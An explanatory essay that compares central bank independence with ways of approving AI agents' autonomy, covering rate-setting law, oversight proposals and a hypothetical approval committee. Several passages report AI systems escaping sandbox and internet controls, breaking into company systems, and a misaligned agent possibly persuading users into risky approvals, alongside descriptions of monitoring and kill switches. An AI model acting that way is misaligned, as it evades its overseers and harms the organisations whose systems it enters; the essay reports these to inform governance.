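# Central bank independence as a model for approving AI autonomy: legislated goals, expert decisions

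## Who sets the goal and who sets the interest rate

Central bank independence is a way of running a country's monetary policy, meaning its interest rates and money supply. Elected politicians write a goal, usually low and stable inflation, into law. Appointed officials then decide how to reach it, and politicians cannot easily instruct them, dismiss them or cut their budget. Many rich countries have changed their laws to adopt this arrangement since the 1990s, according to *Central banks' governance and operations*, a comparison of twelve central banks by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

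AI could in principle be governed on the model of an independent central bank, with a legislature stating the goal and an expert committee deciding when AI systems may act with less human supervision. How much such a committee could borrow from central banks depends on what central banks do, and they differ more than the phrase "independent central bank" suggests. Two terms help in comparing them. A public body's mandate is the goal and powers that a law gives it. An insulated body is one whose decision-makers are protected from day-to-day political direction, dismissal and budget pressure.

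### Inflation and the policy rate

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. Statisticians price a large basket of goods and services every month and compare its cost with a year earlier. If a basket that cost £100 last July costs £102 this July, inflation is 2%. The main British measure is the Consumer Prices Index, or CPI.

A central bank's usual tool against inflation is its policy interest rate. In Britain this is Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank of England pays commercial banks on the money they keep with it. A commercial bank that can earn 4% there without risk has little reason to lend to anyone else for less, so when Bank Rate rises, mortgages and business loans tend to cost more. On a £200,000 mortgage with a variable rate, an extra quarter of a percentage point costs about £500 a year. People with less money left over buy less, and firms put off investment. Shops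 then find it harder to raise prices, workers find it harder to win big pay rises, and inflation comes down.

Interest rates affect inflation slowly. A household with a fixed-rate mortgage pays the same until the deal runs out, and most pay settlements are annual. A common rule of thumb is that a rate change takes one and a half to two years to have its full effect on inflation. Rate-setters therefore have to act on forecasts, and voters face higher mortgage bills and fewer jobs well before they benefit from lower inflation. According to Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015), a post on an economics blog, a central bank must raise rates promptly when inflation rises, and this will sometimes be very unpopular. A central worry in the theory of independence is that politicians in charge of rates would put off raising them.

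### Goal independence and instrument independence

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994), Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence that people tend to conflate. A bank has goal independence when it can choose the final aims of monetary policy, for instance by putting steady output ahead of steady prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose the means of reaching its goals, such as the interest rate, regardless of who chose the goals.

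Debelle and Fischer's example of instrument independence without goal independence was New Zealand, where a contract with the government set the bank's targets and the bank decided how to meet them. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither kind of independence, apart from some technical decisions about how to do it. The Bank of England had little of either at the time, and they described it as "explicitly subservient to the Treasury".

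They thought the New Zealand combination was the right one. Bringing inflation down fast reduces output more than bringing it down slowly, and they did not want officials isolated from politics to settle that trade-off by themselves. They were worried about Germany's Bundesbank, the most admired central bank of the day. In 1991 it knew that inflation was rising and could have prevented some of that inflation by pushing short-term interest rates up to, say, 15%, but this would have reduced output, and it acted more gradually. In the autumn of 1993, with Germany in recession, it could have cut rates quickly to help the recovery, but it again chose to go slowly. Both decisions depended on a judgment about how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation, which a better forecasting model would not have settled.

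So the goal and the instrument are harder to separate than the definitions imply. Even a bank with a fixed target has to decide how quickly to return to it after a shock, and that is to a considerable degree a decision about the goal.

The definition has nevertheless held up well, and people inside central banking still tend to favour its instrument half. In the talk *Central Bank Independence*, Wilkins (2026), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes independence as the freedom to use tools with a legal basis to pursue a clear mandate from the public, with "hard accountability". On this view, a central bank that chooses its own purpose has gone beyond independence.

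### Four legal arrangements

A central bank's independence depends on who sets its goal, who turns that goal into a numerical target, who votes on the interest rate, and who can dismiss or overrule the voters. The table compares New Zealand under its original 1989 law with the United Kingdom, the United States and the euro area today.

| | New Zealand (1989 Act) | United Kingdom | United States | Euro area |
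|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Parliament | Parliament | Congress | Member states, by treaty |
| Puts a number on it | Finance minister and governor, by agreement | Chancellor of the Exchequer, at least once a year | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
| Votes on the rate | No vote: the governor decides | Nine-member Monetary Policy Committee | Twelve-member Federal Open Market Committee | Governing Council: six board members, plus national governors who take turns to vote |
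| Can dismiss | Government, by formal order, including for poor performance | The Bank, with the chancellor's consent, on narrow grounds such as unfitness | President, "for cause" | EU Court of Justice, at the central bank's own request (board members) |
| Can override | Government, by public order, for up to a year at a time | Treasury, in extreme economic circumstances | Nobody, short of a new law | Nobody, short of a new treaty |

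New Zealand was the first country to adopt this arrangement. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 made price stability the purpose of monetary policy and required the finance minister and the governor to sign a public agreement defining it. The first agreement, signed in March 1990, set a target of 0 to 2% inflation. The governor alone set policy and was accountable for the result, and could be dismissed for missing the targets. Ministers could temporarily replace price stability with another goal, but only by issuing a published order. New Zealand has since moved closer to the British model. A committee has made the rate decisions since 2019, and the minister now issues the targets.

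Until May 1997, Britain's finance minister, the chancellor, set interest rates. On 6 May, five days after Labour won the election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set them instead. Parliament then passed the Bank of England Act 1998, which ranks the Bank's two objectives for monetary policy. The Bank must first maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment.

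The Act contains no figure for price stability. The chancellor must set one at least every twelve months, in a letter called the remit. Reeves (2024), in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, kept the target at 2% a year on the CPI. The target is symmetric, so inflation of 1% is as much a miss as inflation of 3%. Nine people then set Bank Rate: the governor, three deputy governors, the Bank's chief economist and four outside experts whom the chancellor appoints. The Treasury kept a reserve power, which no chancellor has used, to direct the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. Such an order needs Parliament's approval within 28 days and expires after three months.

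US law defines the central bank's goals more loosely. In 1977 Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without attaching numbers or ranking them. There was no official inflation target until January 2012, when the Federal Reserve itself chose 2%. It rewrote its strategy for pursuing the target in 2020 and again in 2025, both times without a vote in Congress. The Federal Reserve could not adopt a different purpose, such as reducing inequality. But within its three goals, it decides how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lowering inflation by a percentage point, which comes close to Debelle and Fischer's example of goal independence. Its governors serve terms of up to fourteen years. The OECD lists it as "unclear" whether the executive alone can dismiss the head of the bank, and the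 president's power to remove officials came before the US courts in 2026.

In the euro area, the member states ranked the central bank's goals by treaty. Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes price stability the primary objective, and support for the Union's general economic policies must not interfere with it. The treaty gives no number, so the European Central Bank set one itself. It defined price stability as inflation below 2% in 1998, "below, but close to, 2%" in 2003, and simply 2% in 2021. Inflation of 1.5% would meet the 1998 definition but fall short of the 2021 target, and the bank would have to respond. National leaders appoint the board members for eight years, with no second term, and no finance minister can overrule them. Changing the treaty's goal would require the agreement of every member state.

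So only New Zealand and Britain come close to fitting the formula "legislated goal, expert execution". The European Central Bank chose its own numerical target, and the Federal Reserve decides both its target and how to rank its goals. Even Britain fits imperfectly, because a minister sets the target without a vote in Parliament. In HM Treasury's *Monetary Policy Remit Autumn Statement 2023* (2023), the chancellor promised that "this government will not change the definition of price stability", which implies that a government could change it.

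The same gap would arise with AI. Suppose legislators told an approval committee, the expert body that would vote on AI autonomy, to allow more autonomy "where this is safe", without defining "safe". The committee would then have to decide how safe is safe enough, which would put it in a position like the Federal Reserve's. Under a British arrangement, a minister would have to write down the level of risk the public is to accept, in a form outsiders could check, and sign it every year, which ministers might be reluctant to do.

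### A British decision from remit to vote

The Monetary Policy Committee's July 2026 meeting is a useful example because its members disagreed and gave their reasons. HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025), the chancellor's most recent letter, accompanied that year's Budget and set the inflation target at 2%. The committee was responsible for choosing the interest rate to meet that target.

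War in the Middle East had driven up oil and gas prices. CPI inflation was 3.3% in March, far enough from the target that the governor and the chancellor had to exchange public letters. HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026) is the chancellor's letter. By June inflation had fallen to 2.6%, with motor fuel contributing 0.6 percentage points, and the Bank expected it to rise again later in the year. Bank Rate was 3.75%.

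A British interest rate has no effect on the world price of oil, so the members mostly disregarded the direct effect of energy prices on petrol and heating bills, according to the minutes in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026). They worried about second-round effects, in which workers ask for more pay to cover their bills, firms raise prices to cover the pay, and inflation continues after energy prices have settled.

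The Bank's forecast included a central projection with moderate second-round effects and two alternative scenarios. In the adverse scenario, the conflict flared up repeatedly, energy stayed expensive and second-round effects were much stronger. In the milder one, energy prices fell back and no further second-round effects appeared. All nine members agreed that there was little sign of such effects so far. Some found this reassuring, but others pointed out that the effects take time to appear and that most of the evidence on 2027 pay deals did not exist yet.

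Six members wanted to hold the rate. Markets had already made borrowing more expensive since the war began. The six thought this gave enough insurance for now and that they would learn more by waiting. Swati Dhingra called a rise "disproportionate" because the economy was much weaker than at the start of the previous energy shock in 2022. Alan Taylor worried about lasting damage to the job market.

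The other three wanted 4% straight away. Inflation had been above target for more than five years, and they feared that people were getting used to it. Megan Greene cited staff analysis showing that setting policy for strong second-round effects and then reversing course does less harm than setting it for weak ones and having to catch up. Huw Pill, the chief economist, thought it was hopeless to fine-tune policy to every swing in energy prices and preferred to send a clear signal.

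The chair then proposed keeping Bank Rate at 3.75%, and the committee voted six to three in favour. The meeting ended on 29 July, and the next day the Bank published the result, the minutes, how each member voted and a paragraph from each member explaining why. The government plays a small part in such meetings. A Treasury official may attend and speak but cannot vote. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) lists one, James Bowler, as present at that month's meeting.

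In February the committee's nine members split 5–4, with the four in the minority wanting to cut the interest rate. In November the same nine members voted 8–1 to raise it to 4%, the first increase since 2023. Popowicz (2026), in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, notes that support for a rise had grown from three votes to eight. The dissenter wanted 4.25%, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). Inflation had reached 3.5%, and the Bank expected it to rise to about 5% by the middle of 2027.

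The evidence is not enough to show that the three July dissenters were right. Interest rates act with a long lag, so a quarter-point change in July would hardly have affected inflation by November, and the majority had said all along that it might have to change rates. But the July debate does show how instrument independence works. The members argued over forecasts, risks and timing, using the same target and the same staff analysis, and none of them proposed a target other than 2%.

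### Independence on paper and in practice

All of this assumes that people follow the law, and they may not. Most measures of central bank independence score legal texts, but Debelle and Fischer warned that legal provisions "do not necessarily translate into effective action". They also discuss measuring how often the governor changes. If governors keep leaving early, somebody can probably remove them at will, whatever the statute says about their terms. This measure can also mislead, since a governor who always does as the minister wishes may stay for decades.

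The Federal Reserve gained its autonomy in monetary policy through an accord with the Treasury in March 1951, without a new statute from Congress. During both world wars it had in effect served to finance the government, as Lastra (2025) recounts in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*. Autonomy did not guarantee good results. The Federal Reserve let inflation get out of control in the 1970s and regained its credibility only after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979.

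The OECD treats legal independence as necessary but not sufficient. It argues that clear legal provisions cannot stop politicians from interfering where institutions are weak. Its own comparison suggests that particular legal protections may not be necessary either. It lists both Switzerland and Turkey as countries where the executive alone can appoint and dismiss the governor. The official terms are also similar, at six years in Switzerland and five in Turkey. Yet Turkey's president removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, while Switzerland has had no comparable episode.

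## AI autonomy steps and who approves them now

An AI autonomy step is an authorized increase in what an AI system may decide or do without prior human approval. Most steps concern AI agents, programs built around an AI model that can act as well as write, for example by sending emails, running code, browsing the web or spending money. An approval committee for AI would vote on these steps, which are harder to define than the single interest rate that the Bank of England's rate-setters vote on.

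### A ladder with four rungs

A company that uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices could give the agent any of four levels of autonomy.

| Rung | What the agent does | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Points out invoices that look wrong | Decides on every invoice and pays it |
| Approval | Prepares each payment | Approves each payment before it goes out |
| Objection | Schedules the day's payments for 5 p.m. | Can stop any payment before then |
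| Audit | Pays at once | Checks a sample at the end of the month |

Approving 400 invoices a day at a minute each takes the clerk nearly seven hours, so the company has an obvious reason to move up to the objection rung, where the clerk might open the twenty that look odd and let the rest go through. On the audit rung, a payment to a fraudster may have left the account weeks before anyone looks at it. The upper rungs save time because people check less before the money moves, and they are riskier for the same reason.

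The agent can move up all four steps without becoming more capable. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can choose this deliberately. In their hypothetical example, the agent always has the same model, tools and computer, and the user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. Only the user's role changes, across five levels.

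At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on request. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and asks for changes, but the agent does the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a signature, for instance at a login page. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

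Feng and colleagues' five levels measure how much the user takes part in the work, while the four rungs depend on when a human has to consent, so the two scales do not match exactly. An agent whose user is an approver is on the approval rung for actions that count as consequential and on the audit rung for everything else. Many real agents combine rungs in this way, so a regulator would have to decide which actions need consent. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential.

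They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use the web, a code editor and a bank account has much more agency than one that can only use a calculator, even if the first asks permission at every turn and the second runs all day unsupervised. Giving an agent access to a new system can therefore be as big a step as letting it act without approval.

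A company can also move up the ladder by accident. A clerk who clicks "approve" 400 times a day may stop reading, and the company is then in effect on the audit rung. Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping, and about a misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from its user's, gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They point out that an agent that can earn its own revenue after one easy click is about as risky as one that needs no click.

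According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the field has no standard way to classify how autonomous an agent is, and rules written without one may treat very different agents alike. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three competing measures, based on how well the agent performs tasks, what role the agent plays, and what role the user plays. The choice of measure affects whether there is a decision to approve. If autonomy is measured by task performance, an agent's level rises whenever its developers improve it, and it may rise without anyone deciding that it should. Raising the level on a scale of human involvement requires someone to remove a check, which a committee can vote on.

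### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest applying their levels through autonomy certificates. An outside body would issue each agent a certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which the agent can operate. The body could be a company, a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit such as METR, which tests what AI models can do.

The developer would hand over a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests. If the results matched the case, it would issue the certificate; otherwise it would ask for a new version. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and surroundings, so a developer who gave the agent a new tool for editing databases would have to renew it, though a minor change might get a faster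 review.

An agent's level would depend on how much human help it needed to pass a set of tasks. Testers would first have it do the tasks alone, and if it reached the pass mark, it would count as fully autonomous. If it failed, they would run the tasks again with a person available to approve or reject its actions, then with a person giving advice, and so on until it passed.

This test could give a low autonomy rating both to an agent that stops to ask permission when nobody is there to answer and to one that deletes the wrong files without asking, because both would need help to pass. The two are opposites in terms of safety, so a regulator would need to know what an agent does when it is unsure as well as how much help it needs to succeed.

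The certificate also leaves open the main question of whether an agent's level of autonomy is acceptable for a particular use. The developer would choose the level, such as one at which the agent consults its user, and the outside body would only check that the agent kept to it. Whether an agent at that level should run a hospital's drug orders is a separate judgment about acceptable risk. Feng and colleagues suggest that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, but somebody would still have to decide how safe the system must be.

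### How AI companies approve their own steps

AI companies now mostly make that decision themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The procedure covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and has three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

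During research, the models work in isolated computing environments without live internet access, but they have a great deal of freedom inside them. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Nobody could approve every action of that many agents, and during training huge numbers of actions go ahead without a person checking each one. Instead, software monitors all of the models' activity.

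When OpenAI's staff start using a model for real work, it gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Beforehand, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Staff who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are also generally required to use Auto-Review, which picks out actions that look risky and sends them back to the user. This software therefore sorts routine actions onto the audit rung and suspicious ones onto the approval rung.

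The safety review therefore covers both a model's autonomy and how much it can access. A research model may act without any human sign-off but has access to little. A staff model has access to nearly everything, and the company relies more on the model's good behaviour.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that the committee "supposedly" has the right to halt a model's release.

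OpenAI's reviews have sometimes led it to hold back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI has also moved a model back to an earlier step. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

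Higher levels of autonomy depend on people being able to stop an agent quickly, as an incident on 20 September showed. An agent in training exploited a configuration error to send a question to a chatbot outside its isolated environment. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

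OpenAI has started letting outside organizations evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI also argues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, since AI is harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

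Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a constitution in January 2026 that sets out how Claude should think and behave. It includes an aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust in it increases. Anthropic itself judges when that trust is sufficient.

In central-bank terms, both companies have goal independence as well as instrument independence. No elected body has told either company how much risk the public accepts. The companies may still apply their standards strictly, and OpenAI's pauses were costly.

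### Approving a release and approving autonomy

Public debate about AI approvals is often about whether customers may use a new model. Autonomy is a separate question, because a company can release a model that needs permission for every action, or keep a model internal and let it act freely.

OpenAI's worst known incident involved a model that the company did not plan to release. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that an unreleased research model did most of this. A law requiring approval only before release would not have applied to that model.

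Approving an agent's release also does not determine how much autonomy it will have later. A bank that buys an agent may require approval for its actions at first, then drop that requirement a month later without the developer changing anything. To control that step, a regulator would need authority over the bank as well as the developer.

### What Washington has considered

Several American plans from 2026 would give outsiders a larger role in these decisions. The plans differ in who sets the standard, who applies it and whether the person applying it can refuse approval.

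President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. Its main mechanism is a voluntary review of companies' most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI 17 months earlier, on his first day back in office.

The same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one of the blueprint's three main ideas as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The standards would therefore come from elected state legislators. Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were also circulating a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

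In September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company should have four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses them, and an independent board committee that hears from all of these people and makes sure problems get fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The two-page document creates no legal requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

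The accord's structure resembles what OpenAI already does. It usefully adds an auditor, but if the auditor finds that the controls are failing, they can only report it to the board.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a law because he believes "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names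 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

The speed limit is the part of Amodei's proposal that deals most directly with autonomy. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, which build theirs, with no human involvement. Companies already use AI for parts of this work, such as writing code to filter training data, so a law has to draw a line between routine help and full automation. Amodei would draw it with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models. A "qualified agency" could lengthen the wait substantially. A company could still sell the model to the public during that time if the model had passed its other tests.

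Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of these delays. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer slowdown. In its model, a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait would put it off by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. The group says these estimates are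 very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, limiting what a finished model may do slows progress much more than delaying the next training run, which is a reason to regulate autonomy as well as training and release.

Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports a government power to block models but thinks that even a clear procedure would involve contested judgments, because so little is known about how to assess these risks. Both can be right, since the Bank of England's committee makes contested judgments eight times a year and publishes them. The larger gap in Amodei's plan is the word "unacceptable", because the agency would be choosing its own goal unless Congress defined the term.

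| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who decides | Can the decider block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own review | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders, with a board committee overseeing them | Yes, but only OpenAI's models |
| Autonomy certificate | Developer picks the level | Outside certifying body | It can refuse a certificate |
| June executive order | White House | Companies choose whether to submit models | No |
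| White House Accord | White House and six companies, in general terms | Each company, with an auditor and a board committee | Only the company itself |
| Amodei's testing regime | Congress, if it defines "unacceptable" | Government | Yes: release, training and internal use |
| Amodei's waiting period | Congress sets the starting length | An agency can lengthen it | Yes: use in building new models |

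Other proposals would create a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for American stockbrokers. The government can also already block some uses of AI in other ways. For example, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

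Amodei's plan is unlikely to succeed for now. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and want to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

### A "global central bank for AI"

The most literal use of the central-bank analogy is an internet forum post proposing a "global central bank for AI." The bank would aim for AI to automate between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year. It would hold AI back mainly by limiting the supply of computing hardware, starting with mild measures and moving to severe ones if necessary.

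The writer thought that current progress was mostly fine but that its exponential growth was dangerous. Limiting automation to a fixed number of percentage points a year would make that growth linear. At 0.6 points a year, an economy that was 2% automated would take 80 years to reach 50%. At 0.4 points, it would take 120. Society would have decades to adapt and work out how to make AI safe. The writer preferred an economic target to scores on AI tests because companies would find it harder to manipulate and because everyone understands what it means to lose a job. The writer presented the proposal as a first draft and invited people to demolish it.

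The bank has a numerical target, which the Washington plans lack, but it measures the wrong thing: how much of the world economy AI takes over. If AI took over half a percentage point by answering customer complaints and translating manuals, the bank would be on target and might have to stop there. If a single company let its agents design their successors without supervision, the work might involve only a few thousand people's jobs and hardly appear in the statistics, so the bank could meet its target every year and still miss the most important step.

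Inflation is a better target for a central bank because it is close to the harm people want to avoid. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on risk.

### A hypothetical approval committee

None of the arrangements in the table combines a legislated limit on risk with decision-makers who are hard to dismiss. An approval committee built on the central-bank model would have both. The committee described here is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented.

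The legislature sets by law how much risk the public will tolerate. The limit might be a one in 10,000 chance per year that the autonomy steps in force will together cause an accident that kills more than 100 people. Such a risk probably can't be measured, and a real law might need a different kind of limit. The law also defines the four rungs and lists the kinds of work they apply to, such as running power grids, moving money and doing AI research. An agent needs the committee's approval to move up a rung in any of these fields.

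Nine experts sit on the committee. Each serves a single nine-year term, and one seat opens every year, so a president in office for four years appoints four of the nine. The government can dismiss a member for corruption or incapacity but not for an unwelcome vote. The law fixes the committee's budget several years ahead.

Suppose AI companies let agents propose changes to the code that trains their next models, but an engineer must approve each change. The companies now ask to move to the objection rung, where a change would take effect after an hour unless an engineer stopped it. They say their engineers have become the bottleneck and most approvals are a formality.

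In a trial, the committee's staff plant 200 harmful changes among thousands of ordinary ones. Engineers who have to approve every change miss 12 of them, and engineers who have an hour to object miss 50.

Some members think this is tolerable, because other safeguards would catch most of the 50 and the companies can undo nearly any change within a day. Others reply that a model with harmful goals would select a change that is hard to undo, and that engineers will get more careless as the agents produce more code. One member wants to wait six months for better evidence. The committee votes five to four to allow the objection rung for reversible changes and keep prior approval for the rest. It publishes the staff's results and each member's vote and reasons.

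Like the Bank of England's rate-setters, the members have instrument independence but not goal independence: they decide how to meet the goal but don't set it. None of them could propose accepting a risk of one in 1,000 instead, because the legislature sets the acceptable level of risk.

The committee would also need the power to reduce agents' autonomy, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model. It would have to review its decisions often, because a new model may handle tasks that its predecessor could not, and the same permission would then cover more consequential actions. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, a certificate lapses when the developer changes the model. The committee could adopt the same rule, but companies release new models every few weeks, and its nine members could not hold a trial for each one.

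The Bank of England carries out its own decisions because it pays Bank Rate itself, whereas the approval committee would depend on companies to obey it. An engineer can turn off an approval step with a line of code, and nobody outside the company would know. The committee would therefore need people inside the companies, like Amodei's embedded evaluators, to find out which autonomy step the agents had reached.

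## Why a legislature would tie its own hands

The main economic argument for a legislature to give appointed officials its power over interest rates is that elected politicians, even competent and well-meaning ones, have trouble making promises about inflation that people believe. This problem, called time inconsistency, arises because the best policy to promise is no longer the best one to carry out once others have relied on the promise. Officials who are hard to dismiss may be able to make a credible commitment, meaning a promise that people believe because it is hard or damaging to break.

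### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the argument its standard form and later won a Nobel prize partly for it. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But developers can work out that once a few hundred families live on the plain, the government will prefer building levees to letting their homes flood. The developers therefore build the houses, and the government then builds the levees.

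The argument runs as follows:

1. People act now on what they expect the government to do later.
2. They cannot easily undo what they have done.
3. Once they have acted, the government does better by departing from its announcement.
4. People can see this coming, so they ignore the announcement.
5. The result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

A government can therefore gain by giving up an option, as it does with patents. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, but if a government cancelled patents for that reason, there would soon be fewer new inventions.

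Economic policy is a game against people who anticipate the next move, whereas much of engineering is a game against nature. A river rises to the same height no matter what people expect the government to spend on flood defences. Kydland and Prescott argued that this difference can make policy go wrong even when policymakers aren't "stupid or evil", they consider the future, and everyone agrees on the goal. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls the shared goal the surprising part, since nobody needs a theory to explain why people complain about a greedy despot.

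### The inflation model in numbers

Workers and employers often agree pay a year ahead, so they have to guess what inflation will be. If prices rise faster than they guessed, wages buy less than planned and labour is cheaper for firms, so they hire more people and produce more. A government that wants more output than the economy normally produces can briefly get it by causing unexpected inflation.

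A simple model has the policymaker choose inflation to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = (b(π − πe) − k)² + aπ²

Here π is actual inflation and πe is the inflation people expected. The policymaker wants output to be *k* points above normal, and each point of surprise inflation adds *b* points of output, so the first bracket is how far output is from the policymaker's goal. The second term is the harm from inflation itself, and *a* measures how much the policymaker minds it. Squaring makes a miss of two points four times as bad as a miss of one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains the prize, uses a close variant of this formula with unemployment in place of output.

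Suppose a and b are both 1 and k is 2.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero, and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | (0 − 2)² + 0² = 4 |
| People believe the promise, and the government breaks it | 0% | 1% | (1 − 2)² + 1² = 2 |
| People expect the government to give in, and it does | 2% | 2% | (0 − 2)² + 2² = 8 |
| People expect it to give in, and it holds firm | 2% | 0% | (−2 − 2)² + 0² = 16 |

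If people expect zero inflation, the government does best by surprising them with 1%. That halves the gap between output and its goal while adding only a little inflation, whereas 2% would close the gap but bring the total loss back up to 4.

People who notice this will stop expecting zero. If they expect 1%, the government's best choice is 1.5%, and if they expect 1.5%, it is 1.75%. The government's best choice matches what people expect only at 2%, where inflation is already harmful enough that another surprise isn't worth it. Output is then the same as if the government had kept its promise, but the country has 2% inflation and the loss has doubled from 4 to 8.

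The last row shows why a distrusted government cannot simply start keeping its word. Firms have agreed to pay rises that assumed 2% inflation, so if the government delivers the zero inflation it promised, labour becomes expensive and output falls two points below normal.

For other values of a, b and k, inflation settles at bk/a. A policymaker who cares more about jobs and less about inflation has a lower a, and so ends up with higher inflation without any extra jobs.

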